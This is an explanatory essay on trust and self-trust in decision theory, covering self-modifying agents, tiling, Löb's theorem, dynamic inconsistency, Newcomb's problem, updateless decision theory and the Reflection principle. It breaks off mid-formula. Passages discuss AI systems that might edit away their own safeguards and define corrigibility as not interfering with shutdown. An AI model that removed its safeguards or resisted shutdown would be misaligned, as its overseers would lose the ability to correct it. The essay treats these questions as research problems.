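# Trust between decision-making agents and in one's own future actions

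## What trust between agents means

In decision theory, an agent trusts another if it could change what the other will do but has no preference for doing so. The other may be a separate agent or the same agent at a later time, in which case the relation is called self-trust. Most work on the subject consists of mathematical definitions and theorems about which kinds of agent can rely on which others, and under what assumptions. Economists and philosophers came to the subject by studying people who make plans and then fail to carry them out. Artificial intelligence researchers came to it by studying machines that might rewrite their own code, since a safeguard inside such a machine lasts only as long as the machine has no reason to remove it.

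### A choice that can wait

A program that buys stock for a shop must order one crate on Thursday from one of two suppliers. Supplier A charges £100. Supplier B will announce its price on Thursday morning, and on Monday the program treats £60 and £140 as equally likely. The program can leave the choice until Thursday, or it can edit its own code on Monday so that it will order from a particular supplier whatever B charges.

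Fixing A costs £100, and fixing B costs £100 on average. If the program waits, and its Thursday run picks the cheaper crate, the average cost is halfway between £60 and £100, which is £80. So waiting looks better by £20, but only on an assumption about what the Thursday run will do. Let q be the probability, as the program reckons it on Monday, that the Thursday run picks the cheaper crate at either price, and suppose that otherwise it picks the dearer one, for an average of £120. The average cost of waiting, in pounds, is then

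80q + 120(1 − q) = 120 − 40q

and this is no more than 100 exactly when q is at least one half.

The literature's terms all fit this case. An *agent* is anything that takes in information and selects actions. Its *observation* is the information it has when it chooses. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, count memory as part of the observation, so two Thursdays with the same prices but different records of the past give the agent different observations. A *policy* assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. In the shop, one policy is "order from B at £60, from A at £140". A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a probability. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own goals, which in the shop is the money saved. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's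 credence in each. Saying that a program prefers one action to another means only that its calculation ranks that action higher.

Demski and colleagues distinguish an *agent-moment*, which is an agent at the point of a single decision, from an *agent-over-time*, which is a collection of agent-moments that we group under one identity. The Monday run and the Thursday run are two agent-moments of one purchasing program.

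### The definition, and what it leaves out

Demski and colleagues call one agent-moment the *trustor* and the other the *trustee*. The trustor trusts the trustee if it does not prefer to modify the trustee when given the opportunity. They add that a claim of trust must specify the set of possible modifications.

Whether one agent trusts another depends on the set of possible edits, so a claim of trust is nearly uninformative unless it specifies that set. In the shop, the set contains "always A" and "always B". When q is 0.9, the Monday run trusts the Thursday run because waiting costs £84 on average, compared with £100 if it makes one of these edits. If the set also includes an edit that is certain to install the rule "pick the cheaper", that edit lowers the average cost to £80. The Monday run then prefers the edit and no longer trusts the Thursday run, even though neither the Thursday run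 nor anyone's beliefs about it have changed. With this larger set, the Monday run trusts the Thursday run only if q is exactly 1. If the set is empty, every agent trusts every other.

This definition counts indifference as trust. At q = ½ with the original two edits, for example, the Monday run has no reason either to interfere or to hold back. This is why the conclusion of theorems in the field is usually that an agent does not *strictly* prefer to modify itself. The expected utilities also come from the trustor's own beliefs, so the trustor can trust an agent that is not trustworthy. If the Monday run sets q at 0.9 while a bug makes the Thursday run choose the more expensive crate every time, the Monday run trusts the Thursday run and the shop loses money.

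Not every change an agent makes to itself shows a lack of trust in the ordinary sense. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) points out that some self-modifications are beneficial because they reduce computation time while leaving behaviour essentially the same. Replacing a slow sorting routine, for example, is not a sign that an agent distrusts its future decisions. Anyone checking whether a particular safeguard will last has to include the changes that could remove it in the set of changes they consider.

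Everyday trust differs from the formal definition, which doesn't involve motives. Philosophers who write about trust between people commonly take it to involve optimism that the other person will look after what one has left in their care, often together with some belief about that person's motives or goodwill. In the formal sense, the shop's program can trust a supplier's ordering system that has no concern for the shop, as long as none of the available changes to that system would do better. Conversely, a father who is sure of his toddler's affection still doesn't trust the toddler with scissors in this sense, so he moves them out of reach. Many philosophers also treat trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B *for* some particular thing, and the set of modifications fills a somewhat similar third place in the formal definition.

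*Belief trust* is reliance on another's probabilities as a guide to what is true. A person may adopt a forecaster's 80 per cent chance of rain and still not want the forecaster to plan the weekend, because the forecaster likes different things. Conversely, an agent can think poorly of a trustee's opinions but leave the trustee's choices alone, because the only available changes would make matters worse. Proving that belief trust and shared goals together imply trust in actions requires further assumptions.

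### Successors and tiling

The definition allows the trustor and the trustee to be different agents, not only stages of one agent. A *successor* is an agent that another agent builds or turns itself into. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write that the initial agent decides exactly what its successor will be like, but the successor is more capable, since otherwise there would be little point in making it. They compare the initial agent's problem to royal succession and to setting up an organisation that keeps to its purpose over the years.

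They put successors and later selves under one heading because, to an agent made of the same parts as its surroundings, its future self is just another piece of the environment. They see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and making sure one's own goals stay the same.

Demski and colleagues list several kinds of trust that they would like theorems to cover. One is an AI system trusting its own later versions. Another is people trusting an AI system, where the question is whether they would have reason to wish they had built it differently. A third is an AI system trusting people, as when it has no preference for interfering with someone who comes to shut it down (the literature calls this *corrigibility*). They also use trust as a test of rationality for agents in general, since a decision rule that recommends switching to another is in a sense inconsistent.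 Work on trust between people and AI is at an early stage. MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, advertises one such project to applicants on its page *Abram Demski*. The project models human scientific and philosophical progress as one reasoner and AI progress as another, to study when one should trust the other.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) introduced the word *tiling* for agents whose decision systems approve the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Demski and colleagues apply the word to properties. A set of properties tiles if agents that conform to it are not motivated to change it, meaning that earlier agent-moments trust later ones, relative to modifications that could violate those properties. *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024) treats this as a harsh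 test. An architecture is "no good" in some sense if an agent built to it would, given the choice, turn itself into something that no longer matches it, and Demski thinks most existing decision theories fail. He also wrote that he knew of no one else who had worked on tiling and still did, and the later theorems come from a very small group.

A single desirable property seldom tiles alone. Suppose the shop's program never spends more than £500 a day, but the Monday run could delete that limit. One argument that it won't is that the program aims to keep costs low over the year and has evidence that suppliers' price lists sometimes contain errors. The limit protects against the expensive errors, so deleting it would raise expected costs.

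Every step of this argument may be correct on Monday. But the Thursday run could also delete the limit. To rule that out, the argument must hold again on Thursday, so the Thursday run must still aim at low costs, take pricing errors seriously and choose by expected cost. If the program could exchange its aim for "keep the shelves full" before then, the argument would fail and nothing would protect the limit. So one has to show that the aim and the rule of choice also tile, along with anything their survival depends on. Demski and colleagues conclude that one typically has to study a whole abstract description of an agent. This description can leave out the hardware, for instance, which need not tile as long as it runs the software faithfully.

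A bad set of properties can tile as well as a good one. For example, a program that aims to spend as much as possible may have every reason, given that aim, to keep it.

### Relying on what one cannot predict

The definition so far allows trust that rests on complete prediction. If the Monday run could work out what the Thursday run would do for every price that B might announce, it could check the entries one by one and approve them. But then it could also write the entries down on Monday, and the Thursday run would only have to place the order. Demski makes the general point that it is easy to trust someone when you can anticipate their every action, but that being able to do so is not at all realistic.

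An account of trust must allow for a trustor that cannot predict what the trustee will do. Demski and colleagues credit this requirement to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. It is called the *Vingean principle*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The trustor has to base its trust on more abstract reasoning about the trustee's properties. People do this all the time. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone about to visit a new city plans the driving route but not their individual steps, which they leave to their future self.

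The number of possible policies makes the principle hard to avoid. If B might announce any of fifty prices, the program has 2 to the power 50 policies to choose among on Monday, or about a quadrillion, but only two actions to compare on Thursday. This does no harm in the shop, because the program can choose its response to each price separately. It can't do that when the best response to one observation depends on the response to another. The earlier agent, which is usually less capable, then faces the larger problem.

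The Monday run can be uncertain about what the Thursday run will do for two reasons. First, it doesn't know B's price. This is ordinary uncertainty about the world, and it can remain even if the Monday run knows the policy completely. Second, even with the price and the Thursday program's full code, it may not have computed the answer. This second kind is called *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows.

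Nobody has computed the decimal digit of pi at position 10 to the power 100. The definition of pi determines whether it is a 7, and no experiment would help, but a sensible person who had to bet would give a 7 a probability of about one in ten. The standard Bayesian theory of credence does not allow that answer, because it assumes that an agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs, and such an agent would put the probability at 0 or 1. Demski and Garrabrant show that, under this assumption, an agent cannot believe merely that its future actions will be rational. Believing this amounts to knowing which particular optimal policy its future self will follow, so the situation that the Vingean principle describes never arises. Demski and colleagues have come to prefer the name *computational uncertainty* for this kind of uncertainty, which is perhaps clearer, since the agent lacks computation.

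An agent can use logic to learn something about a computation without running it. In logic, a *theory* consists of axioms, which are sentences taken as given, and rules of inference for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A sentence is *provable in* the theory if some proof ends with it. Checking a proof is mechanical, but finding one can take arbitrarily long. Demski and Garrabrant picture logic as a tree that grows from the seed of its axioms and, for any real agent, never finishes growing. The digit of pi is on a branch that nobody has reached, although a long enough calculation would amount to a proof of its value.

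A provable sentence can be false, because a theory with a false axiom proves false sentences. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem also shows that any consistent theory with enough arithmetic, and axioms that can be listed mechanically, can neither prove nor disprove some sentences.

Early work on tiling used this notion of trust. According to *tiling agents*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, trust between logical agents that share their axioms arises when the first can formally prove that the conclusions of any later agent will be true. Such a proof would seem to satisfy the Vingean principle, since it would cover conclusions that nobody has foreseen. But Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, prevents a consistent agent from proving that everything a successor proves is true if the successor reasons in the same theory.

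## Why an agent may not carry out its own plans (1955–2010)

Löb's theorem is a problem for agents that have to prove things about their successors. But an agent that knows exactly what its later self will do can still distrust it, because it would prefer that self to do something else. Economists came to this problem in the 1950s by studying people who plan to save but then spend the money instead.

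### Plans that expire

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who plans how to spread a fixed stock of money over some period, choosing the plan that looks best today but free to reconsider it at any later date. He concluded that the person generally won't keep to the plan, even if everything turns out as expected. Economists now use the term *dynamic inconsistency* for cases like this, in which the plan an agent judges best at one time is no longer best by its standards at a later time, although the agent has learned nothing surprising.

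The cause is the way the person discounts the future. At time τ, the value of a plan that gives consumption C(t) at each time t is

∫ λ(t − τ) u(C(t), t) dt

where u measures the enjoyment at time t and λ is a weight that depends on how far away t is. Strotz's example is a glass of champagne on 26 September. If he cares about that date because it is his birthday, its importance stays the same as it approaches. If he cares less about it because it is months away, its importance grows as the months pass.

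Suppose a person gives enjoyment a weight of 1 in the current year, 0.5 in the next and 0.4 in the one after. If enjoyment rises with the logarithm of spending, the best plan gives each year a share of the money in proportion to its weight. In 1956, a person with £190 plans to spend £100 that year, £50 in 1957 and £40 in 1958. When 1957 comes, it has a weight of 1 and 1958 has a weight of 0.5. The best division of the remaining £90 is now two to one, so the person spends £60 instead of the planned £50 and leaves £30 for 1958.

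With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the plan would not have changed, since 1957 would count for twice as much as 1958 in both years. Strotz proved that people who discount by distance in time always confirm their earlier plans if and only if the weights have the form λ(t) = kᵗ, which amounts to a constant rate of interest.

Strotz called people who never notice the problem "spendthrifts". People who do notice it can *precommit*, by removing the later options or attaching a penalty to them, or plan *consistently*, by choosing only among plans they will actually follow. Strotz had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant forgoing interest. Alfred Marshall had already observed poor households buying coal in small, expensive amounts to avoid keeping a stock at home. According to George Ainslie's *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Strotz was the first theorist to trace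 such behaviour to the shape of the discount function.

Strotz thought that people would precommit far more often if they were certain of their future tastes and opportunities. A person who precommits gives up the chance to respond to new information.

Under the formal definition, the person in 1956 does not trust the person in 1957 if the possible changes include fixing the 1957 budget at £50. Strotz came close to treating them as separate agents. He wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals" and compared these individuals to brothers who inherit control of an estate one after another, each with his own favourites.

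### Three ways to sail past the Sirens

Strotz took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has himself tied to the mast and tells his crew to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The numbers below are one way to model his choice. He can sail tied or untied, and if he is untied, he chooses again when the song begins.

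| Course | Value to Ulysses beforehand | Value to Ulysses during the song |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to the mast | 8 | no choice to make |
| Untied, and keeps his course | 10 | 3 |
| Untied, and steers for the Sirens | 0 | 7 |

A *naive* chooser picks the plan that looks best now and assumes he will follow it. He sails untied, expecting the outcome he values at 10. When the song begins, he values steering for the Sirens at 7 and sailing past at 3, so he steers for them and ends up with the outcome he had originally valued at 0.

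A *sophisticated* chooser works backwards from the last choice. He sees that he would steer for the Sirens if untied, so he cannot follow the course worth 10. Being tied is worth 8 and steering for the Sirens is worth 0, so he asks to be tied.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended *resolute* choice. A resolute chooser adopts the plan worth 10, which is to sail untied and keep his course, and then carries it out because he adopted it.

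If r is the probability that an untied Ulysses keeps his course, sailing untied has an expected value of 10r, so he trusts his later self exactly when r is at least 0.8. The naive and resolute choosers both assume that r is 1, but the naive chooser is wrong and so trusts an untrustworthy later self, while the resolute chooser is right. The sophisticated chooser assumes that r is 0.

Resolute choice gives Ulysses the best outcome by the standards he had when he made the plan, and it spares him the discomfort of the ropes. But during the song he has to take 3 although 7 is available. Strotz would have called this irrational, since he held that a plan's once having been optimal is no reason to follow it when it no longer is. A defender of resolute choice has to explain why having adopted a plan gives an agent some reason to follow it later, and a forecast that the agent will be resolute doesn't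 explain this.

### What a commitment requires

Hinchman, in *Trust and Will*, argues that trusting the self that formed an intention can give an agent a reason to carry it out. To commit to a later action, he argues, the earlier self must expect the later self to trust it and so have a reason to follow through. The earlier self must also be worthy of that trust. This reverses the formal definition, in which the earlier agent-moment trusts the later one.

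Hinchman contrasts this with relying on yourself because you have checked the evidence that you are reliable. He calls that stance self-alienated, because you manage your later self as though it were someone else. Self-trust needs no such evidence, though it gives way when there is good evidence that the earlier judgement was bad. In one of his examples, Ally has decided to vote for a candidate on the merits. In the queue she is reminded that the candidate's policies would harm her personally, so she votes for the rival and regrets it almost at once. Amy also changes her vote in the queue, but only after hearing new considerations and checking them on her phone, so she doesn't betray her own trust as Ally does. Amy's case isn't dynamic inconsistency in Strotz's sense either, since she has learned something.

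The sophisticated Ulysses looks like a counterexample to Hinchman, because he settles what he will do during the song while expecting not to follow through on his own. Hinchman could answer that asking for ropes is a clear case of managing oneself from outside, not a commitment to keep the course. That seems right, but it limits the argument, because an agent that can bind itself in advance can control its future without forming the kind of intention Hinchman describes.

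An agent may also have a reason to follow through on a plan and still not do so. Ulysses could believe that during the song he will have every reason to trust his earlier judgement, and also that he will ignore it. Hinchman's condition concerns the reason, whereas the sophisticated chooser forecasts the behaviour, and the ropes are worth having because of that forecast. The resolute chooser leaves his later self unbound, so he must trust that self to carry out the plan, and the later self must trust the earlier judgement enough to defer to it.

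### Newcomb's problem and self-binding

In the cases so far, the agent values things differently at different times. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can want to bind itself even though its values never change.

A transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

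*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) ranks an action by its expected utility given that the agent takes it. Given that the agent takes only the opaque box, that box is full with probability 0.99, and the expected payoff is $990,000. Given that the agent takes both boxes, the expected payoff is $11,000, so EDT recommends taking only the opaque box.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) ranks an action by what it would bring about. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the usual way to formalise this, which is to draw a graph of causes and effects, cut the links that lead into the agent's action, set the action directly and trace its consequences. The prediction has already been made, so the action cannot change it. If the opaque box is full with probability p, taking it alone is worth 1,000,000p dollars and taking both boxes is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. CDT therefore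 recommends taking both, whatever p is.

Now suppose the predictor will examine the agent's program tomorrow and the agent can edit the program today. The edit causally affects the prediction, so CDT takes that effect into account. The agent can expect $990,000 if it installs "take one box", but only $11,000 on average if it leaves CDT in place, because it would then take both boxes. By its own calculation, it should pay up to $979,000 for the edit. It doesn't trust its later self, even though it will want money just as much tomorrow as it does today.

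Philosophers describe a theory with this defect as not *self-recommending*. EDT has no such trouble with Newcomb's problem, but Soares and Fallenstein show that it can go wrong elsewhere. In one of their cases, a share-trading AI system assigns a 0.4 per cent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the system perfectly from its code. The researcher sends the system a message asking for $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. The message explains this rule.

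Once the message arrives, paying is a sign that there is no scandal. An EDT system therefore expects to lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so it pays. But when the cases where no message arrives are included, a system that pays loses about $100.2 million on average, while one that refuses loses $0.6 million. Before any message arrives, an EDT system would therefore give up as much as $99.6 million to become one that refuses.

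Soares and Fallenstein argue that CDT's recommendation to replace itself is a problem because the replacement it chooses is not a good one. They consider an agent that will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the agent edit itself to guarantee cooperation, since the copy will inherit the edit and both will get 2. After the copying, CDT treats the other program's behaviour as independent of the agent's own and recommends against the same edit.

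So a CDT agent edits itself to handle problems that start after the edit but remains exposed to those that started earlier. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who predicts the agent's behavior from a stolen copy of its original code. Under CDT, an edit to refuse blackmail cannot affect a prediction based on the old code. They calculate that the agent might pay $49 million to avoid this edit.

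### Binding oneself and performing the bound act

Defenders of CDT can accept that an agent gains by binding itself in advance to take one box, and still hold that taking both is rational. If an eccentric pays a million dollars to anyone who gets hypnotised into eating a candle at noon, getting hypnotised may be rational, but that doesn't make eating the candle rational. Likewise, they say, an agent has good reason to turn itself into a one-boxer before the prediction, but once the boxes are in place, taking both still gains $1,000. On this view, the predictor rewards irrational behaviour, and a theory of rational acts is not at fault when irrational agents collect the reward.

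The dispute is partly about which moment's point of view should count. Greene (2013) observes in *Rationality and Success* that standard decision theory privileges the time of decision. Someone who accepts that will find the defenders' reply natural. But the reply does not remove the failure of self-trust, because the agent before the prediction still prefers to change the agent after it. Anyone deciding which program to install is in the earlier position, and even the defenders advise against installing CDT in a program that will meet such predictors.

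Arif Ahmed has raised a different objection to the reply, which Wolfgang Schwarz discusses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. The simplest argument for taking both boxes is that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports the same principle for sequences of choices, and he gives an example in which CDT violates the principle for sequences. Self-binding shows the tension, because an agent that pays $500,000 to become a one-boxer does $500,000 worse, on average, than one that pays nothing and then takes one box.

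A causal decision theorist can answer that nobody chooses a sequence. On the first day the agent can decline the edit, but it can no more choose "decline, and take one box tomorrow" than the sophisticated Ulysses could choose the course worth 10. I think the sequence is identifiable but not available, and the two sides disagree about which of these facts matters.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a compromise. It treats keeping the commitments one would have made as cooperation with one's past self. This preserves the practical advice without presenting it as a theory of which acts are rational.

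### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) described a case in which the agent has no chance to bind itself. Demski and colleagues use a version with smaller sums. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. You learn of the arrangement only after the coin has landed heads.

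Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = 45

dollars, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. (With a coin biased heavily enough towards heads, refusing would be the better policy.) After the toss, paying simply costs $10. CDT and EDT both advise refusing, since each takes the result of the toss into account before comparing the actions. Someone who knew of the game in advance could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 for failing to pay, but Nesov's timing leaves no moment for that.

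Neither discounting nor the dispute over causes explains this failure. The agent values money the same way throughout, and its beliefs change only because it correctly learns how the coin fell. Even so, its earlier self would have preferred to bind its later self.

People commenting on *Counterfactual Mugging* objected that there could equally well be a second being, "No-mega", that rewards people who would refuse Omega. Suppose that you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, and that No-mega gives $100 to refusers and nothing to payers. Before you meet either, paying has an expected value of 45(1 − p) dollars and refusing has one of 100p dollars, so paying is the better policy only if p is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent. The objection shows that the right policy depends on how likely the agent thought each situation was before it found itself in one, but not that planning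 by policies is a mistake.

### Updateless decision theory

An agent can't sign contracts in advance for games it hasn't heard of, but it can follow a general rule. In 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT), under which an agent responds to what it observes with the action that is best according to its prior beliefs. Unlike a resolute chooser, who keeps to a plan he actually made, a UDT agent acts as it would have planned to act, even if it never considered the situation before.

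Demski and colleagues write Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, as

π\*(o) = argmax over a in A(o) of E(u | π\*(o) = a)

Here o is the observation, A(o) is the set of actions available after it, u is utility and π\* is the agent's own policy. E is the expectation under the agent's prior, before it takes the observation into account, and "argmax" picks the action with the highest value. In the counterfactual mugging, the observation is "the coin landed heads and Omega wants $10". Under the prior, paying in response is worth $45 and refusing is worth nothing, so the agent pays without anyone having to bind it.

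UDT 1.0 chooses its response to one observation at a time, and Dai found in 2010 that it can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with two buttons. Someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the press, then asks again and tells it that this is the second time. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each. It knows these rules throughout.

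Let q be the probability the agent gives to its other press being red, and suppose that its present press tells it nothing about the other. Pressing red is worth 5q dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q). Red is better when

5q > 10(1 − q), which means q > 2/3

At q = 0.7, for example, red is worth $3.50 and green $3. If the agent starts with that belief about each press, it presses red both times and gets $5. Each press is the best response to the other, but the agent misses the better pair. This happens only because the agent can tell the two occasions apart. If they looked identical, a single choice would settle both presses, and UDT 1.0 would choose green.

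Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

π\* = argmax over π in Π of E(u | π\* = π)

where Π is the set of all policies. With the buttons there are four. Green twice is worth $10, red twice is worth $5 and each mixture is worth nothing, so the agent presses green both times whatever it believed beforehand about its own habits. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, spells out the order of the steps. The algorithm finds the best mapping from inputs to outputs before using any input, and then looks up the output for the input it receives. If it remembers the mapping, it never has to calculate an expected utility again.

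As Soares and Fallenstein present it, Dai's UDT chooses by the prior and also assumes that when an algorithm gives some output, every copy of it gives the same output, including the one a predictor runs. They point out that a version of CDT that selected whole policies would still pay the blackmailer who has the stolen code, because it would treat the prediction as independent of its choice. They knew of no fully satisfactory way to calculate what would follow if an algorithm gave an output that it doesn't actually give.

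Both versions of UDT have trouble with self-trust. When q is 0.7, a UDT 1.0 agent values pressing red at $3.50, but it would value pressing green at $10 if it could also edit itself to press green on the other occasion, so it does not trust its other agent-moment. A UDT 1.1 agent has no reason to make this edit because it works out every response in a single calculation, but that leaves the later agent-moment with nothing to decide and conflicts with the Vingean principle. Demski and colleagues proved self-trust theorems for both versions in 2025, but the one for UDT 1.0 needs the assumption that problems like the two buttons do not arise.

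## When to rely on one's own later beliefs (1984–2021)

In the cases so far, an agent distrusts its later self because its values will change or because of its decision rule. An agent may also distrust its later beliefs. If it expects them to be worse than its present ones, it has a reason to decide now, even if its values and decision rule will stay the same.

### The Reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, which tells people to treat their later beliefs as a guide. If P₀ is a person's credence now and P₁ is her credence at some later time, then for any claim q and any number t,

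P₀(q | P₁(q) = t) = t

where the bar means "given that". It follows that her credence now should equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to leave her 80 per cent or 20 per cent confident of rain, she should be 50 per cent confident tonight.

Van Fraassen argued that anyone who violates Reflection will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together lose money whatever happens. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sets out the bets in general form. For example, suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that tomorrow her credence in rain at the weekend will be 0.8, but her current credence in rain, conditional on having that credence tomorrow, is only 0.6. A bookmaker who knows no more about the weather than she does can offer her three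 bets that form a Dutch book.

1. Today she sells him, for $60, a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. They cancel the sale unless her credence tomorrow is 0.8.
2. Also today, they make a side bet. He pays her $10 if her credence tomorrow is 0.8, and she pays him $10 if it isn't.
3. Tomorrow, if her credence is 0.8, she buys the same kind of ticket from him for $80.

Each price is fair by her own credence at the time.

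| What happens | Ticket sold | Side bet | Ticket bought | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence 0.8, rain | −$40 | +$10 | +$20 | −$10 |
| Credence 0.8, no rain | +$60 | +$10 | −$80 | −$10 |
| Any other credence | 0 | −$10 | 0 | −$10 |

If her credence reaches 0.8, she buys back for $80 what she sold for $60. The side bet turns that possible loss of $20 into a certain loss of $10. In general, she loses d(t − n) for every dollar the ticket pays, where n is her credence in q given that her later credence will be t, and d is the probability she gives to having that later credence. If n is above t, the bookmaker takes the other side of each bet, so she avoids a certain loss only if n equals t.

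### Drugs and forgotten dinners

David Christensen's 1991 counterexample to Reflection is a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If someone knows that she will take LSQ this evening and that it will have this effect on her, Reflection requires her to be 99 per cent confident now, while she is still sober, that she can fly.

In a case that William Talbott published the same year, you are eating spaghetti for dinner and know that you will later forget it. You will remember only that you have spaghetti at about one dinner in ten, so your later credence that you had it tonight will be 0.1. Reflection requires you to lower your credence to 0.1 now, even though you are eating the spaghetti. Your later self reasons well but has lost evidence that you have now.

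The bookmaker can still take money from people like these. If the LSQ taker is now 0.1 per cent confident that she can fly, she will sell him a ticket that pays $100 if she can fly for 10 cents, and buy it back this evening for $99. She loses $98.90, but she should not try to avoid the loss by believing now that she can fly. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, reports that most philosophers find Reflection implausible because of such cases. Van Fraassen (1995) remarked that most of his critics' examples resembled the case of Ulysses, who foresees a period when his mind will not work properly. He continued to defend a general form of the principle, but no longer used Dutch books to do so.

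Christensen concluded that a Dutch book made of bets at different times reveals no fault, since a person's beliefs on Monday and Friday need not agree any more than two people's beliefs do. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because a very similar argument supports *conditionalization*, the rule that when you learn E and nothing more, your new credence in q should be your old credence in q given E. On Briggs's view, a person who breaks this rule is incoherent, while the LSQ taker merely suspects, perhaps rightly, that her beliefs will go wrong. Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt by asking whether the beliefs would be incoherent even as suppositions. Mahtani, in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, objects that this test makes the standard for coherence too demanding and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt.

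### Later selves that have learned and reasoned well

The usual repair is to defer only to a later self that you expect to have received true information and to have responded to it rationally. Ned Hall, Simon Evnine and Adam Elga each proposed a condition of this kind, and Briggs turned the idea into a theorem called Qualified Reflection. It says that Reflection holds for a person who is certain that she will update by conditionalization and that whatever she learns will be true. (It also assumes that she knows her own present credences, that exactly one item on a list of possible pieces of evidence will be everything she learns, and that she is certain conditionalization is the right rule.)

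The proof relies on the assumption that she will conditionalize. Any evidence that would bring her credence in q to t must then already support q to degree t by her present standards. Her present credence in q, given that she gets some such evidence, is an average of numbers that all equal t, so it is t. The drug and the forgotten dinner are no longer counterexamples, because neither taking LSQ nor forgetting is conditionalizing on something true.

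But if she has the slightest suspicion that she will update badly, Qualified Reflection gives her no advice. Briggs therefore adds a correction, Distorted Reflection:

P₀(q | P₁(q) = t) = t − D

Here D is the amount by which she expects a later credence of t to overshoot what her evidence will support. In one of Briggs's examples, taken from Patrick Maher, you are 90 per cent certain that a magician, Persi, knows how a fair coin landed. He is so eloquent that you will become completely certain of whatever he tells you. If he says heads, there is a 90 per cent chance that he knows and a 5 per cent chance that he is guessing correctly. So D is 0.05, and your credence in heads, given that you will later be certain of it, should be 0.95.

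Briggs points out that Distorted Reflection follows from the probability axioms. It therefore holds for every later self, however bad, with a suitable D. It helps a person correct for her later opinions but doesn't determine which later selves are good enough to be left alone.

The repair also leaves out some ways of reasoning well. Conditionalization evaluates a later self by the earlier self's standards, and Briggs accepts that it doesn't fit some changes in those standards that people would regard as improvements. It also doesn't describe an agent that learns no new facts but has more time to calculate. A later self-trust theorem for algorithms called logical inductors does address that case. Spohn (2023) judged that there was still no clear idea in the literature of how to amend or complete Reflection.

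### Experts who are unsure of their own credences

Philosophers use *expert* for anything whose credences you have reason to follow, such as a better-informed colleague or your later self, and also for the credences your evidence supports. Following Elga, they call an expert *modest* if it is not certain that its own credences are the expert's. A modest later self, for example, may not know exactly how confident it is.

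Dorst (2016), in *Evidence*, describes three engineers who share complicated evidence about whether a plane is safe. Lois is 50 per cent confident that it is, and Hiedi is 90 per cent confident. Mil is not sure which of them has read the evidence correctly, so she is 70 per cent confident. She then learns that 70 per cent was the right response to the evidence. She should now drop to 60 per cent, because she had gone as high as 70 only out of respect for Hiedi, who she now knows was wrong. Under Reflection, she would stay at 70 per cent.

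No modest expert can satisfy Reflection. Let R be a complete description of the expert's credences. Your credence in R given R must be 1. Reflection says it should equal the expert's own credence in R, but that is below 1 because a modest expert is uncertain of its own credences.

Elga's solution, New Reflection, is that given R, you should have the credences the expert would have after learning R. This gives Mil the correct answer, 0.6. But you can infer almost nothing from it about the expert's credences before learning R, which are the ones the expert will actually use.

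Dorst uses an unmarked clock to show how much this leaves out. Its one hand is equally likely to point to any of twelve positions. Suppose that after glancing at it, you should divide your credence equally between the true position and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 3, you should give a third each to 2, 3 and 4, so you will be two-thirds confident that the position is even. The same happens at every position, so following the evidence always makes you favour the wrong answer to "odd or even?", and you know this before you look. New Reflection still holds, because anyone told exactly which credences the evidence supports, including the expert, could work out where the hand is. Elga had designed the principle to permit this case, but Dorst rejects it as too weak because it does.

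### Trust and Total Trust

Dorst replaced the equals sign in Reflection with an inequality. If P is the expert's credence and π is yours, then

π(q | P(q) ≥ t) ≥ t

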